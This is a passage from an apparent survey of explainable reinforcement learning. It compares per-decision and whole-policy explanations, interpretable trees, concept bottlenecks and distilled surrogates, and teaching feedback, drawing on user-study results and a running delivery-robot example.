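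The success of the reward bars also doesn't show that per-decision explanations are better than whole-policy ones. Participants saw bars for eight states on the highway or five in Ms. Pac-Man and had to generalize from them, so they were using per-decision explanations to learn about the whole policy. The format differed too, with one group looking at still images and the other watching videos. The bars also nearly gave away the answer, because participants were asked which reward mattered more and the bars showed the size of each one. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well.

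#### Four explanations of the same moments

Towers and colleagues used their goal identification test to compare four explanations of the same moments in Ms. Pac-Man. The 100 participants chose among four goals each time, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct | How far ahead it reaches | Format | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | The steps that followed | Video | Recorded behaviour |
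| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 40 steps | Text and chart | The rewards the agent expects |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | One step | Text | The action the agent chose |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | One step | Image | How parts of the screen affected that choice |

Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video clip. Somebody who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least three of four questions right. With the clip, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three right, compared with five to nine for each of the other explanations.

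Participants who saw the reward forecast did about ten percentage points better than guessing, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, and about 30% of the time on average for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign without understanding anything else about the forecast.

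People who saw a statement of the next action identified the agent whose goal was to stay alive 46.5% of the time, but they would have been right 36% of the time just by choosing "stay alive" as often as they did overall (144 of 400 answers). With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently misread the maps because they and the network differ on which parts of the screen matter for a given goal.

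Many participants were confident anyway. With saliency maps, they described themselves as confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers and were right in 24% of those. With the statement of the next action, the 48 "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time, less often than answers given with less confidence. Confidence was a useful guide only with the video clip, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (This leaves out five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct.)

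Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. They gave the video clip 3.56 and the statement of the next action 3.50, although they were right nearly twice as often with the clip. The reward forecast got the lowest rating, 3.01, despite having the second-highest accuracy. A developer choosing an explanation by user ratings could easily have discarded the forecast and kept the statement. People who spent longer on their answers did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.325).

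All four explanations start from a single decision, so this is not a comparison of scopes. They also differ in time horizon, format and source of information, so it is unclear which difference produced the 53%. The clip may have done best because it shows the future, because it is a video, or because it shows real behaviour that people can interpret for themselves. It comes from the agent's training and shows a decision similar to the one being explained, so it resembles a policy summary with a single clip chosen for that similarity. Towers and colleagues emphasise that the two explanations that look into the future did best. Looking ahead may explain the result, but two methods on each side are too few to be sure.

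### Predicting what an agent will do

People can also use a whole-policy explanation to work out single actions. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this with decision trees describing how an agent moves through a 20-by-20 maze. Participants saw the tree and the agent's position, then chose which of five moves it would make next.

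Some of the trees were complete, with every branch ending in an action. Others were contrastive and described how the agent differed from "Alice". Participants had memorised Alice's rule: go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Where the agent did what Alice would do, the branch ended in "same as Alice". A contrastive explanation can be shorter if the agent mostly behaves as people already expect. The researchers tested small trees with four or five end points and large ones with nine or ten, in every combination of sizes.

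People generally answered faster or found the question easier with the complete tree when it was the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, neither tree had a significant advantage. The extra step of working out what Alice would do seems to have offset the benefit of a shorter tree. Forgetting Alice's rule doesn't explain the result, because 98% of participants passed a recall question halfway through.

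The delivery robot might be contrasted with a sensible robot that charges below 30% and otherwise delivers. Under the researchers' definition, the contrastive tree would have three end points, as many as the complete one, so their results suggest that the complete tree would be better for predicting the robot's actions. The contrastive tree would still have the advantage that the two robots differ at only one end point, the dark corridor with a healthy battery, which is the fault. Narayanan and colleagues tested only prediction, but they note that people using DISAGREEMENTS, which shows where two agents choose different actions, chose the better agent more often than people who saw two separate summaries.

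The experiment also shows how demanding these explanations are. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions twice. The remaining participants had easier material than a real policy would provide. The researchers generated the policies at random instead of training them, and kept only those that a small tree could match in at least 99% of sampled states.

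Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of agents that each follow their own policy. In the first of their two studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots would do which tasks and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with a team summary, made up of a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. Each flowchart highlighted what that robot was most likely to do, but combining these doesn't necessarily give the team's most likely plan. The participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, yet they rated the team summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

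The second study tested answers to three kinds of question about particular behaviour: when two robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what happens next. The older method listed only what must happen first. The new method also lists what *may* need to happen, because the robots act independently and the order of their tasks can vary. All 21 participants saw both versions, and they predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new one for all three kinds of question.

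Both studies show that people can miss a lot if a summary or an answer to a question leaves out how the agents depend on each other. They don't show which kind of explanation is more useful, because each study compared explanations of the same scope.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, showed eight experienced strategy-game players an agent playing a simplified strategy game and asked them to rate explanations of both scopes. The whole-policy graph had arrows between the counts of different units on each side, for example from barracks to the soldiers they produce. The per-decision model showed the arrows that applied in one game state, with a number for the strength of each. On a five-point scale, the players gave the whole-policy graph 4.50 for understanding, 4.00 for satisfaction and 3.75 for sufficiency, and the per-decision model 4.63, 4.50 and 4.38.

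The experts seemed to prefer per-decision explanations, but the whole-policy graph didn't show the strength of the arrows, and one expert said that users might at least want to know the direction of each effect. When asked what would happen next in the game, the experts answered 8 out of 8 questions correctly with the per-decision model, and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values and the ability to look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and they didn't test how well the experts could predict with the whole-policy graph.

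### Finding a fault

ASQ-IT lets users request clips of the behaviour they want to see. Amitai and Amir first checked whether people with no training in logic could use its menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, forty people matched queries to videos and written descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from overlooking the part of a query that restricts what happens in the middle of a clip.

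Thirteen graduate students then tried to diagnose a faulty self-driving car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy meant to cause collisions. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which offered 40 clips ranked by importance. All the students first watched two videos of the fault and proposed triggers, then used their tool to check their ideas. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. Before using the tool, students could also earn 2 points by including the exact trigger among several proposals.

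| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score afterwards | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead, with four of its five members having the correct trigger among their initial ideas, but three of them later gave it up for a more general answer that was only partly right. They complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed. HIGHLIGHTS tended to pick moments close to a crash, where the choice of action matters most, and the clips didn't always include the trigger. One participant said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, because they needed evidence that could prove them wrong.

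People using ASQ-IT could ask for such evidence. One student suspected that the trigger was being above another car, possibly only in the second lane. The student requested clips of the car above another in that lane, then clips with no lane specified, and settled on the exact combination. Another student first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, which was completely wrong, but eventually found the right answer.

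With 13 people, the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance, and the groups already differed before they had used their tools on this car. A researcher also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud. The detailed record of what people did is more convincing than the scores because it shows how participants with HIGHLIGHTS came to abandon a correct idea.

### Does each scope suit a different job?

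A common view is that developers should use whole-policy explanations to choose and audit a system, while per-decision explanations suit people who want to know why the system took a particular action. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) sets out this division for AI models in general. *STACHE* (2025) applies part of it to reinforcement learning and argues that explaining a single action matters most in some critical situations.

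The case for using whole-policy explanations to choose between agents is that two agents may act alike in most states, so explaining any one decision is unlikely to reveal how they differ. The experiment by Huber and colleagues partly supports this. People chose well when they saw important and varied clips, but they performed close to chance when they saw random clips, which also represent the whole policy. Saliency maps may have partly compensated for the random selection. A buyer who gets a badly selected summary might therefore choose no better than one who gets a few per-decision explanations, although these studies did not compare the two directly.

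Auditing is harder than choosing because the auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong. Broad coverage should help, but most of the students who used HIGHLIGHTS failed to identify the trigger even with 40 clips from across the car's behaviour. The ASQ-IT group did better by narrowing the search. Their task was easier than a real audit, though, because they already knew that the car was trying to crash and only had to find out when, whereas the delivery robot's owner doesn't know that there is any fault to look for.

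The best evidence that per-decision explanations help people diagnose an action comes from the coffee experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which pictures of what would have had to be different more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses. The other group had no explanation, so a good whole-policy explanation might have helped as much. How much a per-decision explanation helps also depends on the kind of fault. In the coffee experiment, participants had to say what had changed in the agent's surroundings. In the car experiment, they had to find the conditions under which a fault recurs, and they couldn't tell from a single crash whether the lane, the position of the other car or both were responsible. Similarly, someone who sees the delivery robot turn back at 80% battery can learn from a per-decision explanation that the dark corridor is the cause, but they have to look at other states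 to learn that the light makes no difference at 20%.

Septon and colleagues found that people judged an agent's priorities better from reward bars for a few states than from videos. This is evidence against another implication of the usual division, that per-decision explanations teach people little about an agent's general aims. The results for saliency maps and statements of the next action in the study by Towers and colleagues fit that implication much better. Reward bars may have done well because they have a long time horizon, so even an explanation of one choice contains information about the agent's long-term aims. If so, time horizon matters more than scope for judging an agent's priorities.

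A whole-policy explanation can also explain single actions well. Narayanan and colleagues report relatively high accuracy among people who passed their practice questions, all of whom could see a full description of the policy. A small enough tree can both describe the whole policy and explain single actions. Most trained policies don't fit into a tree with ten end points, so the practical reason for using per-decision explanations is often that no readable account of the whole policy is available.

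Some methods explain more than one decision but less than the whole policy. *STACHE* describes an algorithm that starts from a single action and searches for nearby states in which the agent would do the same, along with the smallest changes that would make it act differently. If it started from the delivery robot charging in a dark corridor with a healthy battery, a wide enough search would first find other dark corridors, then dark corridors where the battery is low, and then low-battery states with the light on. It would eventually include every state in which the robot charges, which amounts to the complete rule.

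*BXRL* (2026) argues that such recurring patterns, which it calls behaviours, are a missing level between single actions and summaries of the whole policy. It leaves open whether explaining them helps people. The ASQ-IT clips and the answers that Boggess and colleagues generated both have roughly this scope. People did better with them than with the alternatives tested, but those alternatives did not include explanations of single decisions.

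## Explanations built in before training and explanations added afterwards

If the delivery robot's designer had made its policy a small decision tree, the owner could read the whole rule, including the part about the light. If the policy is a neural network, somebody has to find out after training what it does and describe it. Researchers usually treat this as a difference in timing, which can mean when somebody chooses the structure of the explanation, when a program or a person produces it, or when its audience sees it.

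| Explanation of the robot | Choice of structure | Production | When the owner can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-ended tree that controls the robot | Before training | During training, which fills in the tests | Any time after training starts |
| A surrogate tree that imitates the robot's network | Usually after training | After training | Before the robot enters service, or later |
| A clip of a similar moment from training | Usually after training | Recording during training, selection afterwards | When the owner asks about a decision |
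| "It is charging because its battery is at 22%" | Before or after training | At the moment of the decision | At once, or in a report the next day |

Only the policy's structure can be set before training, because there is no learned behaviour to explain yet. For example, the designer can require the policy to be a decision tree with at most three end points, but training determines which tests the tree uses.

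Surveys that deal with timing mostly use two categories, "intrinsic" and "post-hoc". Puiutta and Veith assign methods to these categories by when each method extracts its information, but they describe an intrinsic model as one built to be simple enough to read. Its owner may well read it for the first time long after training. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use "interpretability" for the intrinsic kind and "explainability" for the post-hoc kind. Krajna and colleagues instead sort methods mainly by the number of time steps involved, and Saulières sorts them by what they explain.

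Explanations produced during training fit neither category well. An explanation of a half-trained neural network isn't intrinsic, because nobody designed the network to be readable, and it comes too early to be post-hoc.

Researchers also disagree about which of the two categories some methods belong to. PIRL, by Verma and colleagues, produces policies written in a human-readable programming language. The designer first writes a sketch that restricts which programs are allowed. A neural network then learns the task, and the method searches for a program that behaves as much like the network as possible. Puiutta and Veith class PIRL as intrinsic, while Saulières lists it among the surrogates. Both classifications are reasonable, because the designer restricts the program's form before training, but the program imitates a trained network.

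### What a designer can fix before training

A designer can restrict the form of the policy, for example to a tree or a program, or restrict its inputs to concepts people have names for. The designer can also keep different kinds of reward separate during training, which makes reward decomposition possible later.

#### Trees

A tree of depth *d* checks at most *d* conditions before it reaches an action, and it has at most 2^d end points. The robot's rule needs a depth of only 2. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 end points.

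Trees are hard to train by the usual method, which adjusts each number in a policy slightly in the direction that increases reward. Moving a battery threshold from 30% to 30.1% usually changes none of the recorded actions, so the training program can't tell which direction is better. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by replacing each yes-or-no test with a gradual one:

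μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of inputs, β gives each input a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the test switches from no to yes. The result μ is the share of the decision that goes to the "yes" branch. Suppose the robot's test uses only the battery, with φ = 30 and α = 0.5. At 32% battery, μ is 0.73. If the "yes" branch delivers with a probability of 99% and the "no" branch with 1%, the robot delivers with a probability of about 73%. Raising the threshold slightly now lowers this probability slightly, and the training program can use that change to adjust the threshold.

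The resulting tree is hard to read because every test can mix all the inputs and every decision follows all the branches at once. Silva and colleagues therefore convert it into an ordinary tree after training. In each test, they keep only the input with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. At each end point, they keep only the most probable action.

This conversion can change the policy a great deal. Let b be the robot's battery level from 0 to 1, and let L be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. A single mixed test, "deliver if b + 0.8L is at least 1.1", reproduces the robot's entire rule. With the light on, the robot delivers if b is at least 0.3. With the light off, it never delivers, because b cannot exceed 1. The conversion keeps only the battery term, so the test becomes "deliver if b is at least 1.1", and the converted robot would only ever charge.

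*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of damage "information loss" and shows a severe case in Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports large losses on several tasks, both for converted trees and for trees that imitate a neural network.

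Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with a method called SYMPOL. The agent acts using ordinary yes-or-no tests on single inputs, and SYMPOL treats these tests as gradual only when calculating how to adjust them. The policy is therefore an ordinary tree throughout training, and people read the same tree that was trained. The trees have about 50 nodes on average, counting both tests and end points, and performed about as well as unrestricted models in most of the environments tested. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also trained complete trees directly and found their method competitive with training a tree to imitate a network.

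SYMPOL uses a separate neural network to estimate future reward during training, so even a perfectly readable tree shows what the agent does in each situation but not how much reward that is expected to bring. The robot's owner would see that it charges in the dark, but not that charging there is expected to earn only 0.2 points more than delivering.

#### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck policy has two stages. A concept predictor turns the raw input, such as a camera image, into answers to questions that people understand, and a policy then chooses an action from those answers alone. If the delivery robot used a camera, its predictor might answer "no" to both "Is the battery below 30%?" and "Is the light on?" If the robot charges because its predictor mistook a lit corridor for a dark one, the owner can see the error and correct that one answer.

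The second stage isn't necessarily readable. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small neural network for it. If there are few concepts, someone could still list the network's action for every combination of answers, as with the robot's two concepts, which have only four combinations. But for the video game Pong, Raman and colleagues selected 57 of 228 concepts. With yes-or-no answers, these have about 10^17 combinations, although an agent meets only a tiny fraction of them.

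The paper's main contribution is a way to choose the concepts. Two states with the same answers are merged into one input to the policy, so the method tries to choose concepts that separate states with very different Q-values. The abstraction error, ε, is the largest difference in Q-value for the same action between any two merged states.

Suppose the robot may have only one concept. If that concept is the battery, the policy can't tell lit and dark corridors apart when the battery is healthy. The Q-values of delivering there are 8.0 and 5.0, so ε is 3. If it is the light, the policy can't tell low and healthy batteries apart in a lit corridor, where the Q-values of delivering are −5 and 8.0, so ε is 13. The battery is the better choice because its ε is smaller. Raman and colleagues also prove that the restricted policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount factor. With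 ε = 3 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 2,400 points. The highest Q-value is only 8, so this guarantee would be no use to the robot's owner.

A robot that receives only the battery concept can't learn the light habit, so leaving the light out before training prevents the fault. If the light is only left out of an explanation afterwards, the robot still has the fault, but the explanation doesn't show it.

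Using too few concepts, or predicting them inaccurately, can make a policy much worse. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies that balance a pole on a cart scored at most 38 with two concepts. They scored at most 43 when concept predictions were 85% accurate, but a policy with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77. In simulated tests where a program corrected half of the concept predictions, the new selection method earned the most reward in all four environments, though in one its lead was only 0.5%. These tests didn't show whether real users would notice which predictions were wrong.

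Somebody also has to supply the concepts. *CDE* (2025) criticises several earlier methods for needing predefined concepts, which may differ between environments. In *Prism* (2026), adding a bottleneck to agents that play the board game Go did not measurably worsen their play, but the bottleneck's concepts have numbers instead of names. When the researchers replaced the moves associated with concept C16 with random legal moves, the agent's win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. The concept is important, but a Go player can't tell what it means from the label "C16".

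### Distilling a trained policy into a tree

If the policy is already a neural network, researchers can train a tree to imitate it, which is called distillation. Distilled trees are more common than directly trained ones. Saulières lists 17 works that fit trees to existing policies and 10 that train trees as policies.

A well-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It needs a trained network (the teacher) and the teacher's Q-values, and it produces a tree (the student) as follows:

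1. Run the current student and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no student yet, so the teacher acts.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the teacher's expected future reward there minus the Q-value of the worst action.
4. Draw a new sample in which states with higher weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
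5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then test all the trees and keep the best one.

VIPER runs the student because small mistakes may take the student to states that the teacher never visits. If all the examples came from the teacher's games, the student wouldn't know how to recover. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that students trained on their own states did better than students trained only on the teacher's, in simple control tasks and with simulated robots.

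The weights reflect how much the choice of action matters. For a teacher that always takes its best action, they equal the scores that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select video clips.

Multiplying the delivery robot's weights by how often each situation occurs gives the make-up of the first sample:

| Situation | Share of visited states | Weight | Share of VIPER's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | 20% | 8 | 42.8% |
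| Battery healthy, light on | 76% | 2.8 | 57.0% |
| Battery healthy, light off | 4% | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The share of states that reveal the bad habit drops from one in 25 to about one in 470. A tree with three end points could still reproduce the habit if the sample were large enough to include some of those states. A tree with only two would learn "charge below 30%, otherwise deliver".

The weighting makes trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, while an older method that treats all states equally needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. But VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) says that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well.

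### What 96% fidelity means

The surrogate "charge below 30%, otherwise deliver" has 96% fidelity, but all its errors occur in the few states that reveal the bad habit. The rule is always right in lit corridors. In dark corridors, which make up 5% of visited states, it is right only when the battery is low, which is 20% of the time. Fidelity also depends on where the robot works. If the robot moved to a building where the lights were off half the time and its battery was low as often as before, fidelity would fall to 60%, although neither the robot nor the rule had changed.

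Whether this matters depends on what the tree is for. Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy whose safety they could prove, so they meant the tree to replace the network. By the robot's own estimates, it would lose only 0.008 points per decision (4% of 0.2) if it followed the simple rule instead of its network, and it would drop a useless habit. The tree is therefore a good replacement for the robot's policy but a misleading explanation of it.

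Imitation can also introduce faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which scored perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checks all possible situations then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The network didn't fail in that situation, so the tree would have misled anyone who used it to explain the network. To make the tree a sound replacement for the network, the researchers only had to add one test at the top, and they proved within seconds that the new tree never loses.

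### Rudin's argument for built-in explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should use readable models from the start when the stakes are high. Her examples come from courts, hospitals and other places where models classify people or cases, not from reinforcement learning. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does.

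She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and people don't know when, she concludes, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

The robot's surrogate illustrates this danger, but researchers can respond by measuring fidelity and looking at the disagreements. If a program compared the rule with the robot's network in 10,000 visited states, it would find about 400 disagreements, all in dark corridors with a healthy battery. An owner who received this list along with the rule would know when not to rely on the rule, and would have found the bad habit too. This works only for the kinds of state that somebody thinks to test. Rudin's premise also doesn't apply to explanations that aren't meant to cover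 everything. For example, "The robot charges whenever its battery is below 30%" is incomplete but always true.

Her next premise is that a second model can make the same predictions for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, if the corridor lights always went off at night, a surrogate that was given the time but not the state of the light could predict all of the robot's actions with the rule "it charges at night or when its battery is low". Measuring fidelity on ordinary days would never expose the error, so somebody would have to turn the lights on at night and see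 what the robot does.

Rudin also argues that explanations can leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. When something goes wrong, engineers also have to check two models instead of one, as the faulty Pong tree illustrates.

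Rudin's last premise is that readable models often don't perform much worse than unreadable ones, at least when the inputs are meaningful to begin with. Without it, her argument would not persuade a designer who expected a large loss in performance. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes a possible law against using an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. She concedes that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies earn money by keeping their models secret.

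Rudin's proposal is conditional and would not apply to a task on which readable models do worse, so such a task isn't a counterexample. How much she has shown about trained agents therefore depends on how often readable policies perform as well as neural networks.

### How well readable policies perform

Puiutta and Veith take it for granted that simpler models perform worse. The results from 2025 and 2026 show that it depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 end points and compared their average rewards:

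| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Simulated swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Simulated walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree matched the swimming robot's network exactly, and in LunarLander it did better than its teacher, perhaps because that network had overfitted its training. The walking and running robots earned only about half as much reward with trees as with their networks, and Ringer and Tokic suspect that those trees were too small. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a running robot had come much closer to its teacher's reward (4,014 against 4,189), but that teacher was weaker and the tree had 9,757 nodes. Neither result shows what a tree trained directly on the task could achieve.

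Kohler and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies: ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, weighted sums and very small neural networks. No type was best across all tasks. A tree offered the best combination of reward and simplicity in Pong, and a small neural network did in LunarLander. The number of inputs mattered most. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs in the version they used, but none of them solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

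#### Whether people could read them

A tree with 9,757 nodes is explicit, but nobody could hold it in mind. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out one action and reading the whole policy, which correspond to per-decision and whole-policy explanations. They estimate the difficulty of the first by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and of the second by the size of the policy when written as a plain program. Trees choose actions quickly because each decision follows only one branch, but a small neural network can be a shorter program than a tree. A large tree may therefore explain single decisions well and the whole policy badly.

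Ringer and Tokic prune a tree to make it smaller. They count how often the agent reaches each part, remove the parts it uses least, and undo any removal that lowers the reward too much. In one version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 end points scored 236.5 on average, one with 116 scored 137.9, and one with 32 scored 206.4. Individual landings varied so much that the 116-end-point tree's lower score may be due to chance, but the smallest tree still averaged above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task.

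This method would start pruning the delivery robot's full tree at the end point for dark corridors and a healthy battery, since the robot uses it least. Removing it would make almost no difference, so the habit would disappear from the tree. That is an improvement if the pruned tree controls the robot, but if the network still does, the owner loses the branch they most needed to see.

Size also doesn't indicate whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives formulas, described as interpretable, for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One of them begins with 7.37 and adds or subtracts small multiples of inputs with labels such as x₂, x₄ and x₅. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but it explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x₅ is. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues produced avoids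 this problem because its inputs are the position and movement of the ball and paddle. Its teacher had learned from raw screen images, so somebody had to extract those quantities first.

### Comparing what people learn

Neither Kohler and colleagues nor Ringer and Tokic tested their policies with people. Ringer and Tokic say user studies are still needed to show whether a smaller tree is easier to understand. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, names studies with people as the most pressing need for concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

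Silva and colleagues ran a user study that compared a tree, a rule list and a neural network as decision aids. It shows whether people work better with a readable policy than with an unreadable one, but not whether explaining the network afterwards would have helped them as much.

The reward-bar experiments by Septon and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of timing. Researchers have to separate the rewards before training to get the bars, whereas they can select video clips from any trained agent. People did better with the bars, but the bars and videos also differed in scope and format, so timing may have played no part.

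A tree looks the same on paper whether it controls the agent or only imitates it, and a fair comparison would have to allow for this. People should understand two identical trees equally well, so the difference would appear only when researchers scored their predictions against the agent's real behaviour. Someone who had learned the two-ended surrogate would miss the robot's light habit, while someone who had learned the full tree could predict it, provided the extra branch didn't make the tree harder to learn.

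## Explanations given while the agent is being trained

If the delivery robot's owner found out during training that it charges in dark corridors for no reason, they could still correct it, perhaps by giving it more practice with the lights off. If they found out after training, they would have to retrain the robot or put up with the habit.

Explanations produced during training may be for a teacher or a developer. A teacher decides what to show the agent next, so they need to see the explanation before the next lesson. A developer may only want a record of how the policy changed, which they can read after training ends.

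An explanation given to a teacher during training goes out of date as soon as the agent learns something new. It can improve the agent, the teacher's understanding of the agent, or both. For example, a teacher who gives more varied examples may train a better robot but still be unable to predict what it will do.

### Watching the robot try

People without programming skills can teach a robot by demonstration. They perform the task, often by guiding the robot's arm, and a program derives a policy from the recordings. But it is hard for the teacher to know what the robot can already do in situations they haven't shown it.

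Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested several ways to give teachers this information. They scored each teacher's efficiency:

efficiency = share of test cases the robot can handle / number of demonstrations

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics taught a small robot arm to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting area. With no feedback, their median efficiency was 7.6%. It rose to 13.4% when they saw a picture of the path the robot would take from each of 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red. Rules about where to demonstrate next brought it to 14.0%, which was not a significant further improvement.

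The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Instead of looking at a picture, they watched the robot attempt the task. There were four groups of nine:

| What the teacher saw during a session | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| No attempts by the robot | 12.8% |
| An attempt at the plant they had just demonstrated | 13.9% |
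| Attempts at plants they chose themselves | 15.3% |
| Attempts at the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% |

Only the fixed set of five plants made a significant difference. The robot's attempt at the plant just demonstrated can reveal a mistake in that demonstration, but not whether the robot can pick any of the others. Teachers who chose the test plants themselves could have checked this, but apparently didn't know which ones to try.

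The result is less impressive than it looks, because the efficiency score tends to be higher for teachers who give few demonstrations. Across all sessions, the group that saw the five fixed attempts left the most gaps, with 827 plant positions that they hadn't demonstrated and the robot couldn't handle, compared with 485 to 619 in the other groups. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so watching all five took about two minutes of a 15-minute session. Sena and Howard acknowledge that these teachers may have run out of time. Early demonstrations usually add more than later ones, so a group with time for only a few would tend to score well whatever feedback it got. The number of demonstrations that added almost nothing is better evidence that the feedback helped. This group gave only six, compared with 39 to 54 in the other groups, and a shortage of time wouldn't easily explain such a large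 difference.

Four fixed tests could cover every combination of the delivery robot's battery level (low or healthy) and the light (on or off). They would always reveal the bad habit, but someone would have to think to include the light.

### Whether teachers understand the robot better

Neither of these experiments tested what the teachers understood. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) added prediction tests in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*. They recruited 26 university staff and students, most of whom rated their experience of robotics and machine learning at 4 or more out of 7. Each person taught a simulated robot to cross a grid to a preferred goal if it could get there within a given number of moves, and otherwise to a second goal.

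Participants taught the robot in rounds of five demonstrations. After each round, a program worked out which rewards would account for the demonstrations and derived a policy from those rewards. Half the participants then watched five animations of the robot following this policy from different starting points.

The program chose animations to reflect the robot's proportion of successes and failures. It simulated the robot from positions across the grid and counted a run as a success if it ended at a goal the teacher had demonstrated. If 70% of the runs succeeded, the teacher would see three successes and two failures, because the program rounded the number of failures up. Everyone, including people who saw no animations, saw the percentage of starting positions from which the robot succeeded. They could stop once this percentage exceeded 95%, or after ten rounds.

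After the first and last rounds, participants predicted the robot's next move in five random states and its final destination from five others. The average numbers of correct answers were:

| Prediction (out of 5) | No animations | Animations after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next move, after the last round | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Destination, after the first round | 1.90 | 3.30 |
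| Destination, after the last round | 3.90 | 4.80 |

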